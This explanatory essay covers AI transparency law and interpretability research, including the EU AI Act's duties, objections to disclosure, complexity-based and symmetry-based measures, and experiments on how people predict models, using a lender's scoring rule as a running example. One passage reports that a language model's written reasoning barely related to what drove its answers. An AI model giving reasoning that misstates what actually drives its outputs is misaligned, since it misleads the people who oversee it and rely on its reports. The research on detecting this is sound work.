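Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will make transparency a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness. Providers (such as a firm that develops a credit-scoring model) must design these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers (such as a lender that uses the model) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 13* page.

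The provider must also supply clear and complete instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs. When appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for specific groups of people. If the imaginary mortgage bank had bought its model from a provider under these rules, it might have noticed the problem in the performance figures for these groups before anyone sued.

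Article 13 combines the two senses of transparency, since the instructions are a form of disclosure and the design requirement concerns understanding. But it requires only limited understanding. A lender can know that a score of 5 means approval, and how often such scores are wrong, without knowing how the model produced the score. Providers must describe a system's ability to help explain its outputs only "where applicable", so the wording does not appear to rule out a network that nobody understands. The instructions also go to the lender rather than the applicant.

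These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were behind schedule. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026)
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, listed in Annex I (originally 2 August 2027)

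The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year when the Act takes full effect. Even then, the rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore buy a model in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 13 applying to it.

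Other transparency duties, under Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission explains that providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Certain providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A company can meet these duties without revealing anything about how its model works.

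### Objections to full disclosure

Neither the Index nor the AI Act requires companies to publish everything. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) starts from the proposal that organisations open their data, their models and their use of those models to everyone, then tests it against four objections concerning privacy, gaming of the algorithm, competition and disclosed information that nobody can use.

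The objections to transparency are weak for simple ranking algorithms, such as those that travel sites use to rank hotels. The data are customer reviews, which people write for the public to read. Hotel owners who learn that cleanliness affects their ranking will clean the rooms. Openness also helps the site compete, because travellers have little reason to trust a secret ranking. The calculation is usually just a weighted sum, so it is easy to explain.

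Predictive models are different because their inputs are only signs of the outcome they predict. A clean room is part of what makes a hotel good, but a low debt ratio only suggests that a borrower will repay. As in Lipton's FICO example, borrowers can improve that ratio without becoming more likely to repay. The objection that transparency invites gaming is therefore stronger for some inputs than for others. If a lender reveals that missed payments count against applicants, they have a reason to pay on time, which is what the lender wants. Secrecy is easier to defend for the profiles that tax inspectors and airport security staff use, because the people they are looking for would try hardest to avoid matching those profiles.

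Transparency threatens privacy mainly when the training data is published. A loan model learns from real customers' incomes and defaults, and publishing those records could expose the customers. The lender could publish the model and only a summary of the data, but de Laat argues that nobody can properly account for a model without examining the data behind it. For example, if past loan officers were prejudiced, the model may have learned that prejudice from their decisions. An inspector with confidential access could check for this without making anyone's records public.

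Companies also regard their algorithms as intellectual property, and de Laat finds it more surprising that public institutions are just as secretive. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the Index's list and stay in business. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many upstream points, on average, as the rest. These scores are weaker evidence about companies such as OpenAI and Google, which compete to build the most capable models and may have more to lose by revealing how they train them. Confidential inspection would reduce that risk too.

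The remaining objection is that the public gains little from seeing a model that is too complicated to understand. De Laat proposes making models easier to understand, either by designing them that way or by explaining them afterwards, even if this means losing some accuracy. But disclosing a model has some value even if people can't understand it. Outsiders can test a secret system by submitting cases, as with the ten mortgage applications, but de Laat notes that this is laborious and reveals only a limited amount. With a copy of the bank's model, an auditor could run a hundred thousand invented applications in an afternoon, changing one detail at a time.

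De Laat concludes that, for now, oversight bodies should have full access and the general public normally should not. This deals with most of the objections, but it requires the public to trust that the overseers are competent and independent. The non-profit Partnership on AI is more worried about private disclosure. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses how well 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models. The Partnership observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that this cannot create the trust that public disclosure does.

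The two positions conflict less than they seem, because de Laat is concerned with datasets and algorithms, while the Partnership is concerned with effects. The objections about privacy and gaming apply much less to publishing effects. A lender can publish the share of applicants it refuses in each racial group without exposing anyone's loan record or revealing any of the weights in its formula.

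## Can interpretability be computed from the model alone?

A scorer can check what a company has disclosed without testing whether anyone understands it. It would be convenient to measure interpretability the same way, with a program that takes in a model and returns a number. A regulator could then set a limit, and a lender could show that its model met it without recruiting volunteers. Doshi-Velez and Kim placed such measures at the lowest of their three levels, as proxies for experiments with people. Proposed measures range from counting a model's parts to defining mathematically what a particular person can understand.

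### Counting parts and steps

The usual size measure for a linear model is its number of non-zero coefficients, since an input with a coefficient of zero has no effect. For a decision tree, it is the number of nodes (the questions and final decisions) or the depth. Another measure is the number of steps a person or computer needs to produce one output.

These counts can conflict. If the lender considers only applicants with two missed payments or fewer, the scoring rule and the tree from the first section make identical decisions.

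| Count | Scoring rule | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3 numbers (two weights and the cut-off) | 4 questions (one on missed payments, three on income) |
| One applicant | 4 steps (two multiplications, a subtraction and a comparison) | 2 questions |

The rule is smaller as a whole, but the tree takes fewer steps to use, so the ranking depends on which of Lipton's two kinds of simulatability matters more. If the lender accepted up to ten missed payments, the tree would have 12 questions, but each applicant would still answer only two.

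Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, propose counting every operation a computer performs to run the model on one input. They count three operations for each branch of a tree and two more for the final decision. In their example, one input passes five branches and needs 17 operations, while another passes ten and needs 32, so a single tree's score depends on the input. Anyone comparing a tree with a formula also has to decide how many comparisons are equivalent to one multiplication, and the models themselves don't determine the answer. In a test with 1,000 people, trees were the only type of model for which participants' accuracy clearly fell as the count rose.

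Path length can also overstate how much an applicant needs to know. The tree checks both income and missed payments for an applicant who earns 60,000 and has missed none. But even with two missed payments she would need only 55,000, so her income alone guarantees the loan. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, 2022) proves that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large for some functions, and finds it throughout published trees and trees built by several learning algorithms. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives an example tree in which up to 60% of the features on some paths are redundant.

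Izza concludes that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) goes further and calls the interpretability of trees a misconception. That seems too strong, because a person can still follow a path that contains an unnecessary question. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* also accepts that redundancy doesn't make an explanation incorrect, and Izza describes efficient ways to remove the unnecessary features. The redundancy does count against using path length to measure how complicated the reason for a decision is.

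### How hard is it to explain a decision?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, replace the size of a model with the amount of computation needed to answer questions about it. They consider one type of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is easier to answer for that type. Their main questions are:

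- *Minimum change required*: what is the smallest number of features that would have to change for the output to change?
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of features that guarantees the output, whatever the values of the others?
- *Counting completions*: if some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a positive output?

Barceló and colleagues study models with yes-or-no features. To fit the scoring rule into this form, suppose that applicants earn either 40,000 or 60,000 and have missed either no payments or two. There are four possible applicants:

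| Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0 | 12 | Approve |
| 60,000 | 2 | 6 | Approve |
| 40,000 | 0 | 8 | Approve |
| 40,000 | 2 | 2 | Refuse |

The applicant with a score of 12 would lose 6 points for two missed payments and 4 for the lower income. To find the minimum change that leads to a refusal, we start with the larger loss. Her score falls to 6, which is still enough. With the lower income as well, it falls to 2 and the lender refuses, so two features must change.

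To find the minimum sufficient reason, we keep her most valuable feature and give the other its worst value. With no missed payments and an income of 40,000, she scores 8, so her clean payment record alone guarantees approval. By contrast, changing either feature would get the refused applicant the loan, so only both features together guarantee his refusal.

The same method works for a linear model with a thousand features. A program sorts the features by how many points they contribute to the decision and works down the list. This works because a feature in a linear model is worth the same number of points whatever the other features are. In a network with middle layers, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so there may be no single order.

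Counting is easy here because there are only four possible applicants. Three are approved, including one of the two with missed payments. But each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible applicants, and with 30 features there are more than a billion.

Barceló and colleagues classify each problem by how quickly the work can grow with the size of the model:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear threshold models | Multilayer networks |
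|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams generalise decision trees by allowing separate branches to lead to the same later question. The lender's rule is a linear threshold model because it compares a weighted sum with a cut-off.

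"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and computer scientists generally treat problems that can be solved in polynomial time as manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most experts believe that none exists. coNP-complete problems are similar, except that a computer can quickly check a counterexample rather than a proposed answer. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a proposed answer is difficult. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and experts believe they are harder still.

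A program can count the approvals in a tree by adding up the number of inputs that reach each approving leaf. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder, because one feature may rule out several leaves, and the program has to find the fewest features that together rule out every leaf with the opposite decision. In a linear model, sorting is enough to find the smallest sufficient reason, but it doesn't help count approvals, because a huge number of combinations can reach the cut-off.

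These results support the common belief that trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, since decision diagrams do better on every question. Linear models also do better than networks on every question except counting, where the two are in the same category. For linear models, though, a program can count exactly and fairly quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, like the lender's 2 and −3, and can approximate the count efficiently otherwise. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for networks in general.

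In these results, neither trees nor linear models are better overall. Linear models are better for finding the smallest sufficient reason, and trees are better for counting the inputs a model accepts. A lender that has to give reasons for refusals might therefore choose a linear model, while one that has to report how many types of applicant it would accept might choose a tree.

Barceló and colleagues also use a finer classification to compare networks of different depths. They show that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided the weights have limited precision and a widely held but unproved assumption is true. More generally, they show that it is harder for networks with 9*t* + 27 layers than for networks with 3*t* + 3, where *t* is any positive whole number, so the result does not establish that adding a single layer makes a network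 harder to interpret.

This approach describes the hardest cases in a class of models as the models get larger, so it cannot give a regulator a score for one particular model. The network with 13 weights and constants from the second section belongs to the hardest class in the table, but if its two inputs are yes-or-no features, anyone can answer every question about it by running it on all four possible inputs. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case and depends on which questions they chose.

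### Different questions, different rankings

Later research has confirmed how much the choice of question matters. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) study models whose workings are fully visible, including decision sets (collections of if-then rules). Each rule is easy to read, but some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for decision trees. Many of these computations become manageable if, for example, the explanation is known to be short or the model has few rules.

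*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) analyses groups of models that vote on the output. When the number of models is small and fixed, most of the questions remain manageable for trees but not for linear models. A tree and a linear model that seem equally easy to understand on their own can therefore form groups that differ greatly in how easy they are to understand.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) compares explanations of single decisions with explanations of a whole model. It relaxes the definition of a sufficient reason so that the chosen features only have to preserve the output with a given probability. This makes explanations shorter but creates a complication, shown in the table of four applicants.

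Suppose all four are equally common. The applicant who earns 60,000 and has missed two payments is approved. If we fix none of her features and choose an applicant at random, the probability of the same decision is 3/4. If we fix her two missed payments, it falls to 1/2, because one of the two applicants with missed payments is refused. Fixing a feature has made the explanation worse, so a program that adds or removes features one at a time can easily go wrong.

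Averaged over all four applicants, the probability of the same decision is 5/8 with nothing fixed, 3/4 with missed payments fixed, and 1 with both features fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls when more features are fixed. A program can therefore start with all the features fixed and remove them one at a time until removing any other would bring the average below the required probability. The remaining set may not be the smallest possible, but every feature in it is needed to reach that probability.

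This takes polynomial time for decision trees, and also for neural networks if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, because the program can run the network on every example. Trees then lose their advantage over networks for this question about the whole model. Finding an equivalent explanation for a single decision is NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem) even for a tree. An explanation of the whole model would tell the mortgage auditor which features generally determine the bank's decisions, but it might not tell a particular applicant why she was refused.

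### Defining interpretability by what a user can predict

The scoring rule's size and complexity do not depend on who reads it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, include the reader in their definition of interpretability. A symmetry is a property that stays the same under some change. They propose four symmetries, the first of which they call *inference equivariance*.

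The idea is that a user should get the same answer in two ways. She can run the model and translate its output into her own terms, or she can translate the input into her own terms and predict the output herself. If *m* is the model, τ is the translation and *h* is the user's own way of predicting, the condition is:

h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x

An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), illustrates this with a model that sorts pictures of digits. In the translation, the model's two inputs, X₁ and X₂, mean "is it a one?" and "is it red?", and its output, Y, means "is it even?" The user knows that every picture shows either a zero or a one.

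| Picture | Model's input (X₁, X₂) | Model's output, then translation | Translated input, then user's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | (0, 1) | 1, so even | Not a one, red, so even |
| Plain zero | (0, 0) | 1, so even | Not a one, not red, so even |
| Plain one | (1, 0) | 0, so odd | A one, not red, so odd |

The last two columns agree in all three rows, but the table doesn't include a red one. If the model labeled a red one even, the user would get it wrong, and she couldn't have foreseen the mistake from the table.

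To be certain, she would have to check every possible input. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, and *n* inputs have 2ⁿ. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Both papers wrongly describe this as more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. Their point is still correct, because a computer that checked a billion images a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

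*Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts that, without further restrictions, any function satisfies the condition for some possible user with some translation. It also treats interpretability as a matter of degree, so a model can be partly interpretable if the two routes agree on only some inputs. By this standard, the loan officers who predict their network's decisions from a card understand the network very well, even if they are wrong about what causes those decisions.

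Barbiero and colleagues therefore conclude that being able to predict a model's outputs is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability. They add three conditions.

*Information invariance* requires that a much smaller summary of the input contain everything relevant to the output. If a loan application has a hundred fields but the decision depends only on income and missed payments, the user can check combinations of those two and ignore the rest. This makes the first condition more practical to test. Testing for this invariance would also expose a network that relies on addresses, because the address would still affect its decisions when income and missed payments were held fixed.

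*Concept-closure invariance* requires that the translation preserve meaning. "Black" can be translated as the French *noir* because both words apply to the same objects, but not as *un* ("one"), even if every black object in a small sample happens to be a one. If the lender's model uses household income but the applicant thinks "income" means her own salary, she could do the arithmetic correctly and still predict the wrong decision.

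*Structural invariance* requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that usually answers "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is present, and a student who can think only in terms of weighted sums. If the student gives each input enough weight to produce a "yes" on its own, both inputs together produce an even stronger "yes", which is wrong. A researcher who can also subtract something when both inputs are present can avoid this error. The same model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

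Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that these four conditions are sufficient. They also respond to the machine learning researcher Kevin Murphy, who wrote in a 2023 textbook that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. They argue that their definition is universal because it takes the user into account, and three of the four conditions refer to the user explicitly. This is a reasonable answer to Murphy, but it means that nobody can apply the definition using the model alone.

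### The Standard Interpretable Model

A follow-up paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), tries to turn this approach into measurements. It first describes a user who has a fixed vocabulary, attaches a definite meaning to each word and has limited time to think. It then sets out three premises for this user, each with a test that gives zero when a model satisfies that premise.

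The first premise is that the model and the user must rank things the same way on each concept. If the user thinks one apple is rounder than another, the model must give that apple a higher score for "round", but the size of the difference doesn't matter.

The second is that the output must depend only on these shared concepts. For small changes to the input, the test measures the share of the resulting change in the output that lies in directions that leave the concepts unchanged. The score is 0 if none of the change lies in those directions and 1 if all of it does. Suppose the lender adds a third input for the applicant's district, with a weight of 4, and the user's concepts are only income and missed payments. The weights are now 2, −3 and 4, so the share outside the user's concepts is 4² / (2² + 3² + 4²) = 16/29, or about 0.55.

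The exact figure depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in single units of currency instead of tens of thousands, the weight on income would shrink to 0.0002 and the result would rise to about 0.64, although every decision would stay the same.

The third premise is that the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can follow. For a user who can follow only linear functions, the output at any point must equal the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side. The function *c* meets this condition because the average of *c* + δ and *c* − δ is *c*, but *c*² does not, because the average of (*c* + δ)² and (*c* − δ)² is *c*² + δ².

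Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing models. They took an image of a handwritten digit, made copies with increasing amounts of red and had three models that handle both images and text rank them. The models' rankings often differed from the correct order and from one another. Two of the models could give a different answer when the researchers swapped the positions of the same two images. One of these, Moondream2, ranked the images perfectly once the researchers matched each image to the most similar example in a sorted set, so the information needed to rank them was present inside the model.

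They also tested Steerling-8B, a language model designed to use about 33,000 labelled concepts. Its predictions depended almost entirely on around 500 of them, with a score below 0.1 on the second test. But 500 concepts are far too many for a person to consider at once, and when the researchers limited the model to 16, its predictions became worse. When the language model Qwen2.5 wrote out its reasoning alongside an answer, its score on the same test stayed above 0.8, which suggests that the written reasoning had little to do with what determined the next word.

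The paper's most ambitious claim is that a model can satisfy the premises without becoming less capable. In an experiment with small language models trained on children's stories, a model that used only 623 concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one, meaning it was much worse at predicting text. Adding a separate channel for information outside the concepts closed most of this gap. The researchers could switch the channel off in one version, leaving a purely concept-based model, but that model predicted text about as badly as the one built with concepts alone. With the channel on, the output also depends on information outside the shared concepts, which the second premise was meant to prevent.

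### Changing the labels and the reader

None of these measures of size and complexity changes when the scoring rule calls income "factor 7". The rule still has two weights and takes four steps to use, and a computer can find its minimum changes and sufficient reasons just as fast. But a refused applicant who learns that she needs "more of factor 7" doesn't know what to do.

The definitions based on symmetry do detect it, because the applicant no longer has a sound translation. They are so strict about meaning that they can reverse the usual ranking. *The Standard Interpretable Model* rates linear models and decision trees as failing all three conditions, while several neural networks that use labelled concepts pass at least two. Linear models and trees fail because nothing in them guarantees what their inputs mean. This is a serious problem if the inputs are pixels, but much less so for a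 lender whose form clearly defines "income" and "missed payments". The rating is best understood as a warning about what the model itself guarantees. It does not establish that an applicant would find a concept-based network easier to understand than the scoring rule.

A tree's size and complexity scores are the same for a statistician and an applicant, however differently they understand it. A symmetry-based measure can give a different result for each reader, but someone must first describe the words each one uses, what they mean by them and what kinds of calculation they can follow, and the model contains none of this information.

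Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues recognise this, and think researchers should use studies with people to assess the choices that depend on the user. Once the premises are fixed, they think, whether a model satisfies them can be checked mathematically, without such studies. This is correct but incomplete, because a regulator also needs to know whether the premises describe real applicants. For instance, the lender's two-weight rule and a linear model with 10,000 inputs both pass the straight-line test. To exclude the larger model, the regulator would have to limit the number of inputs, and it would need experiments with people to determine whether that limit should be five, fifty or five hundred.

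## Can people predict a model whose workings they can see?

Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed in 1988 to judge learning programs partly by how well people perform with their help. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise his criteria:

- A *weak* learner predicts better as it receives more data.
- A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules.
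- An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

A network that scores loan applicants can meet the weak criterion, and an algorithm that produces the lender's scoring rule can meet the strong one. The algorithm would meet the ultra-strong criterion only if loan officers who had the rule judged new applicants better than officers who had only studied the past loans.

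### Learning a rule from a machine

Muggleton and colleagues based their method on the reading tests schools give children. They define a program's comprehensibility as how accurately people, on average, can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again.

The participants were 43 students who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. They worked on an invented chemistry problem with the same structure as the concept "grandparent", disguised so that nobody would recognise it. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, had found the correct rules. One group of 22 students first tried to find the rules from the same examples. Thirteen of them wrote down an answer, and only one was correct.

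The other 21 students in that group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they read Metagol's rules, their average on a matching test rose to 5.24. Some of this gain could have come from practice, but a second group of 21, who saw the rules without trying the problem first, averaged 4.33. Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

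The size of the gain is harder to interpret. If five of the seven questions were true-or-false, as in the team's earlier experiment, guessing on those five would earn 2.5 points on average. A score of 1.76 would then suggest that many students gave no answer or chose "don't know". The rules may have made students more willing to answer as well as better informed.

The earlier experiment, with 78 students, used programs that defined family relations. Students understood the programs better when they used words such as "father" instead of meaningless labels, which is the "factor 7" problem again. A program's length was a poor guide to its difficulty. Written out in full, "great-grandparent" takes eight rules and "ancestor" only four, but "ancestor" refers to itself. Across all versions, students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on "great-grandparent" and 4.2 on "ancestor". Everyone saw "ancestor"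 last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

Machine-learned rules can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that people given some of these rules did significantly worse than people who learned without help. They propose a "cognitive window" with two measurable limits, and only rules inside it helped people. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes one limit, which is that a rule does harm if learning it means searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage.

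Researchers still use Michie's strictest criterion. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, or choosing which examples to ask about. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the criterion as a central objective for AI systems that do science, and adds that different scientists may need different explanations.

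### Predicting apartment prices

Metagol's rules were correct, so students who applied them properly also got the right answers. Most learned models make mistakes, and a person who predicts such a model perfectly will have the wrong answer whenever the model does. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) separated people's ability to predict a model from their ability to get the right answer, in four experiments with 3,800 people. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

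Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and its number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had two features or eight, and whether participants saw its coefficients (the weights) or a black box.

The two-feature model was simple:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

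An apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet comes to $840,000, which the researchers rounded to $800,000 on the screen. They built the eight-feature model so that its rounded predictions matched those of the two-feature model for nearly all the apartments in the experiment. Differences in people's behaviour therefore came from how the models were presented rather than from the quality of their advice.

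The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After practising on ten apartments, they went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The averages for the ten ordinary apartments come from the final version of the paper, published in 2021:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
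|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers expected, people were best at predicting the small model with visible coefficients, but their average error was still $132,000. Rounding would have put anyone who did the sum off by at most $50,000, so many participants must have estimated instead. The people who could see all eight coefficients did worse than everyone else, including those who saw no coefficients and had only the practice examples. Both models are simulatable in Lipton's sense, since a person with a calculator could work through either in a minute or two, but that did not ensure that participants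 would do the calculation.

Being better able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers had expected people who saw the small, visible model to stay closer to its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature black box. The gaps between people's predictions and the model's were $155,000 and $151,000 respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference. Following the model would have made people more accurate. According to the published apartment data, its rounded predictions were wrong by about $165,000 on average, while people who had its help were wrong by at least $232,000. People with any kind of help were still much more accurate than people with none.

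A second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. The results were much the same.

### Catching the model's mistakes

The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone and gives a total price of $1,516,000. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but they were confident that the model overvalued it.

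People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the excessive price than people who saw a black box, although the researchers had expected visible coefficients to help people notice the problem. The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People without a model made the best estimates of its price, and people who saw coefficients made the worst.

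In the third experiment, the difference between visible and hidden coefficients disappeared. Its 999 participants (after one exclusion) first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments, and only then saw a model and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

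Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave similar weight to the predictions of the small, visible model and the eight-feature black box. They also gave about as much weight to a black box labeled "Human Expert" as to one labeled "Model". This time, people who saw coefficients were as good as everyone else at correcting the mistakes on the unusual apartments.

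Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible explanations for the change. The first was information overload, meaning that the coefficients might have distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people had studied each apartment before they saw any coefficients. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen, so those who understood the model best may have anchored on its mistake.

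The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, removed the guessing step and so removed that anchor. Half the participants also saw a red message on the unusual apartments, which told them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take it into account. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these average estimates:

| | 726 square feet, three bathrooms | 350 square feet, three bathrooms |
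|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction before rounding | $1.52 million | $1.14 million |
| Coefficients visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients visible, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the coefficients estimated about $110,000 more for each apartment, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot fully explain the result. The remaining differences were not statistically significant when people saw the message. This fits the idea that the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment.

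"Overload" may be too strong a word, since these participants saw only two coefficients and a constant. Seeing the calculation may instead have made the price look justified, and the message may have given people a reason to doubt it. The researchers did not record what people looked at or thought about, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

The message also required someone to know which apartments were unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until someone requests them. A lender could follow the second suggestion by having its officers read an application before seeing the score.

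The three coefficients hindered people who were trying to price an apartment, but they were very useful to the researchers, who were looking for the model's weaknesses. The researchers could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, and they used this to design the cases where it would fail.

### Interpretability as a latent property

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. They call it a latent property, which researchers have to infer from its causes and effects. Similarly, a coach can change an athlete's training and time her over a mile, but has to infer her fitness from them.

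Researchers can vary a model's number of features, the visibility of its coefficients or the design of the screen. They can then measure how well people predict its output, how closely they follow it when it is right and how often they correct it when it is wrong. A claim that one model is more interpretable than another should therefore specify what the researchers varied and what they measured. "Linear models are interpretable" specifies neither, so it is a guess about what an experiment would show rather than a finding such as "people who saw two coefficients predicted the model's output more accurately."

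The experiments raise a difficulty for this view. Scientists usually infer a latent property from measurements that rise and fall together. Here, the small, visible model helped people predict its output, made no clear difference to how closely they followed it, and made it harder for them to correct its large mistakes. The three measurements might reflect one property along with separate influences such as attention, or they might reflect three different abilities. The apartment experiments do not settle this question of construct validity. A lender that wants its officers to catch a model's errors should therefore test that directly, because officers who predict the model well may still miss its errors.

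### Trees, formulas and small networks

The apartment experiments used only linear models. Slack and colleagues compared three types of model by asking each participant to work out a model's output and then say what it would be after a small change to one input. They give the example of a defence lawyer, who may need to check a client's risk score and argue about how a changed detail would affect it.

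The models were tiny. They had between two and five inputs, with names such as *a* and *b*, and the network had only three neurons in its middle layer. People saw the tree as a diagram. For logistic regression and the network, they filled in a worksheet that took them through the arithmetic. On the changed input, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks in which to repeat them. The results cover the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said that they had tried properly:

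| Model | Output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The models' scores fall in the order most researchers would expect. For the network, people's accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from chance once an input changed. But scores were also low for the supposedly interpretable models. Nearly a quarter of people gave the wrong output for a small tree while looking at a diagram of it, and fewer than half answered both questions correctly for logistic regression.

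Some of the difference may come from the worksheets. The last step for logistic regression was to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more, so people could have skipped the calculation and checked the total for a minus sign. The lender's scoring rule also requires only a check of the total. A better worksheet might have raised people's scores without any change to the model.

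People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. However, the only models they tested at that size were networks, so they could not tell whether the number of operations or the type of model was responsible. They also describe six studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants, on collections of if-then rules. More complicated rules made people slower but not significantly less accurate, so time and accuracy are not interchangeable measures of difficulty.

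Presentation matters even when the logic is the same. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables and trees with two kinds of written rule. For applicants with up to two missed payments, the lender's scoring rule looks like this as a decision table:

| Income | No missed payments | One | Two |
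|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 25,000 to 39,999 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 40,000 to 54,999 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 55,000 or more | Approve | Approve | Approve |

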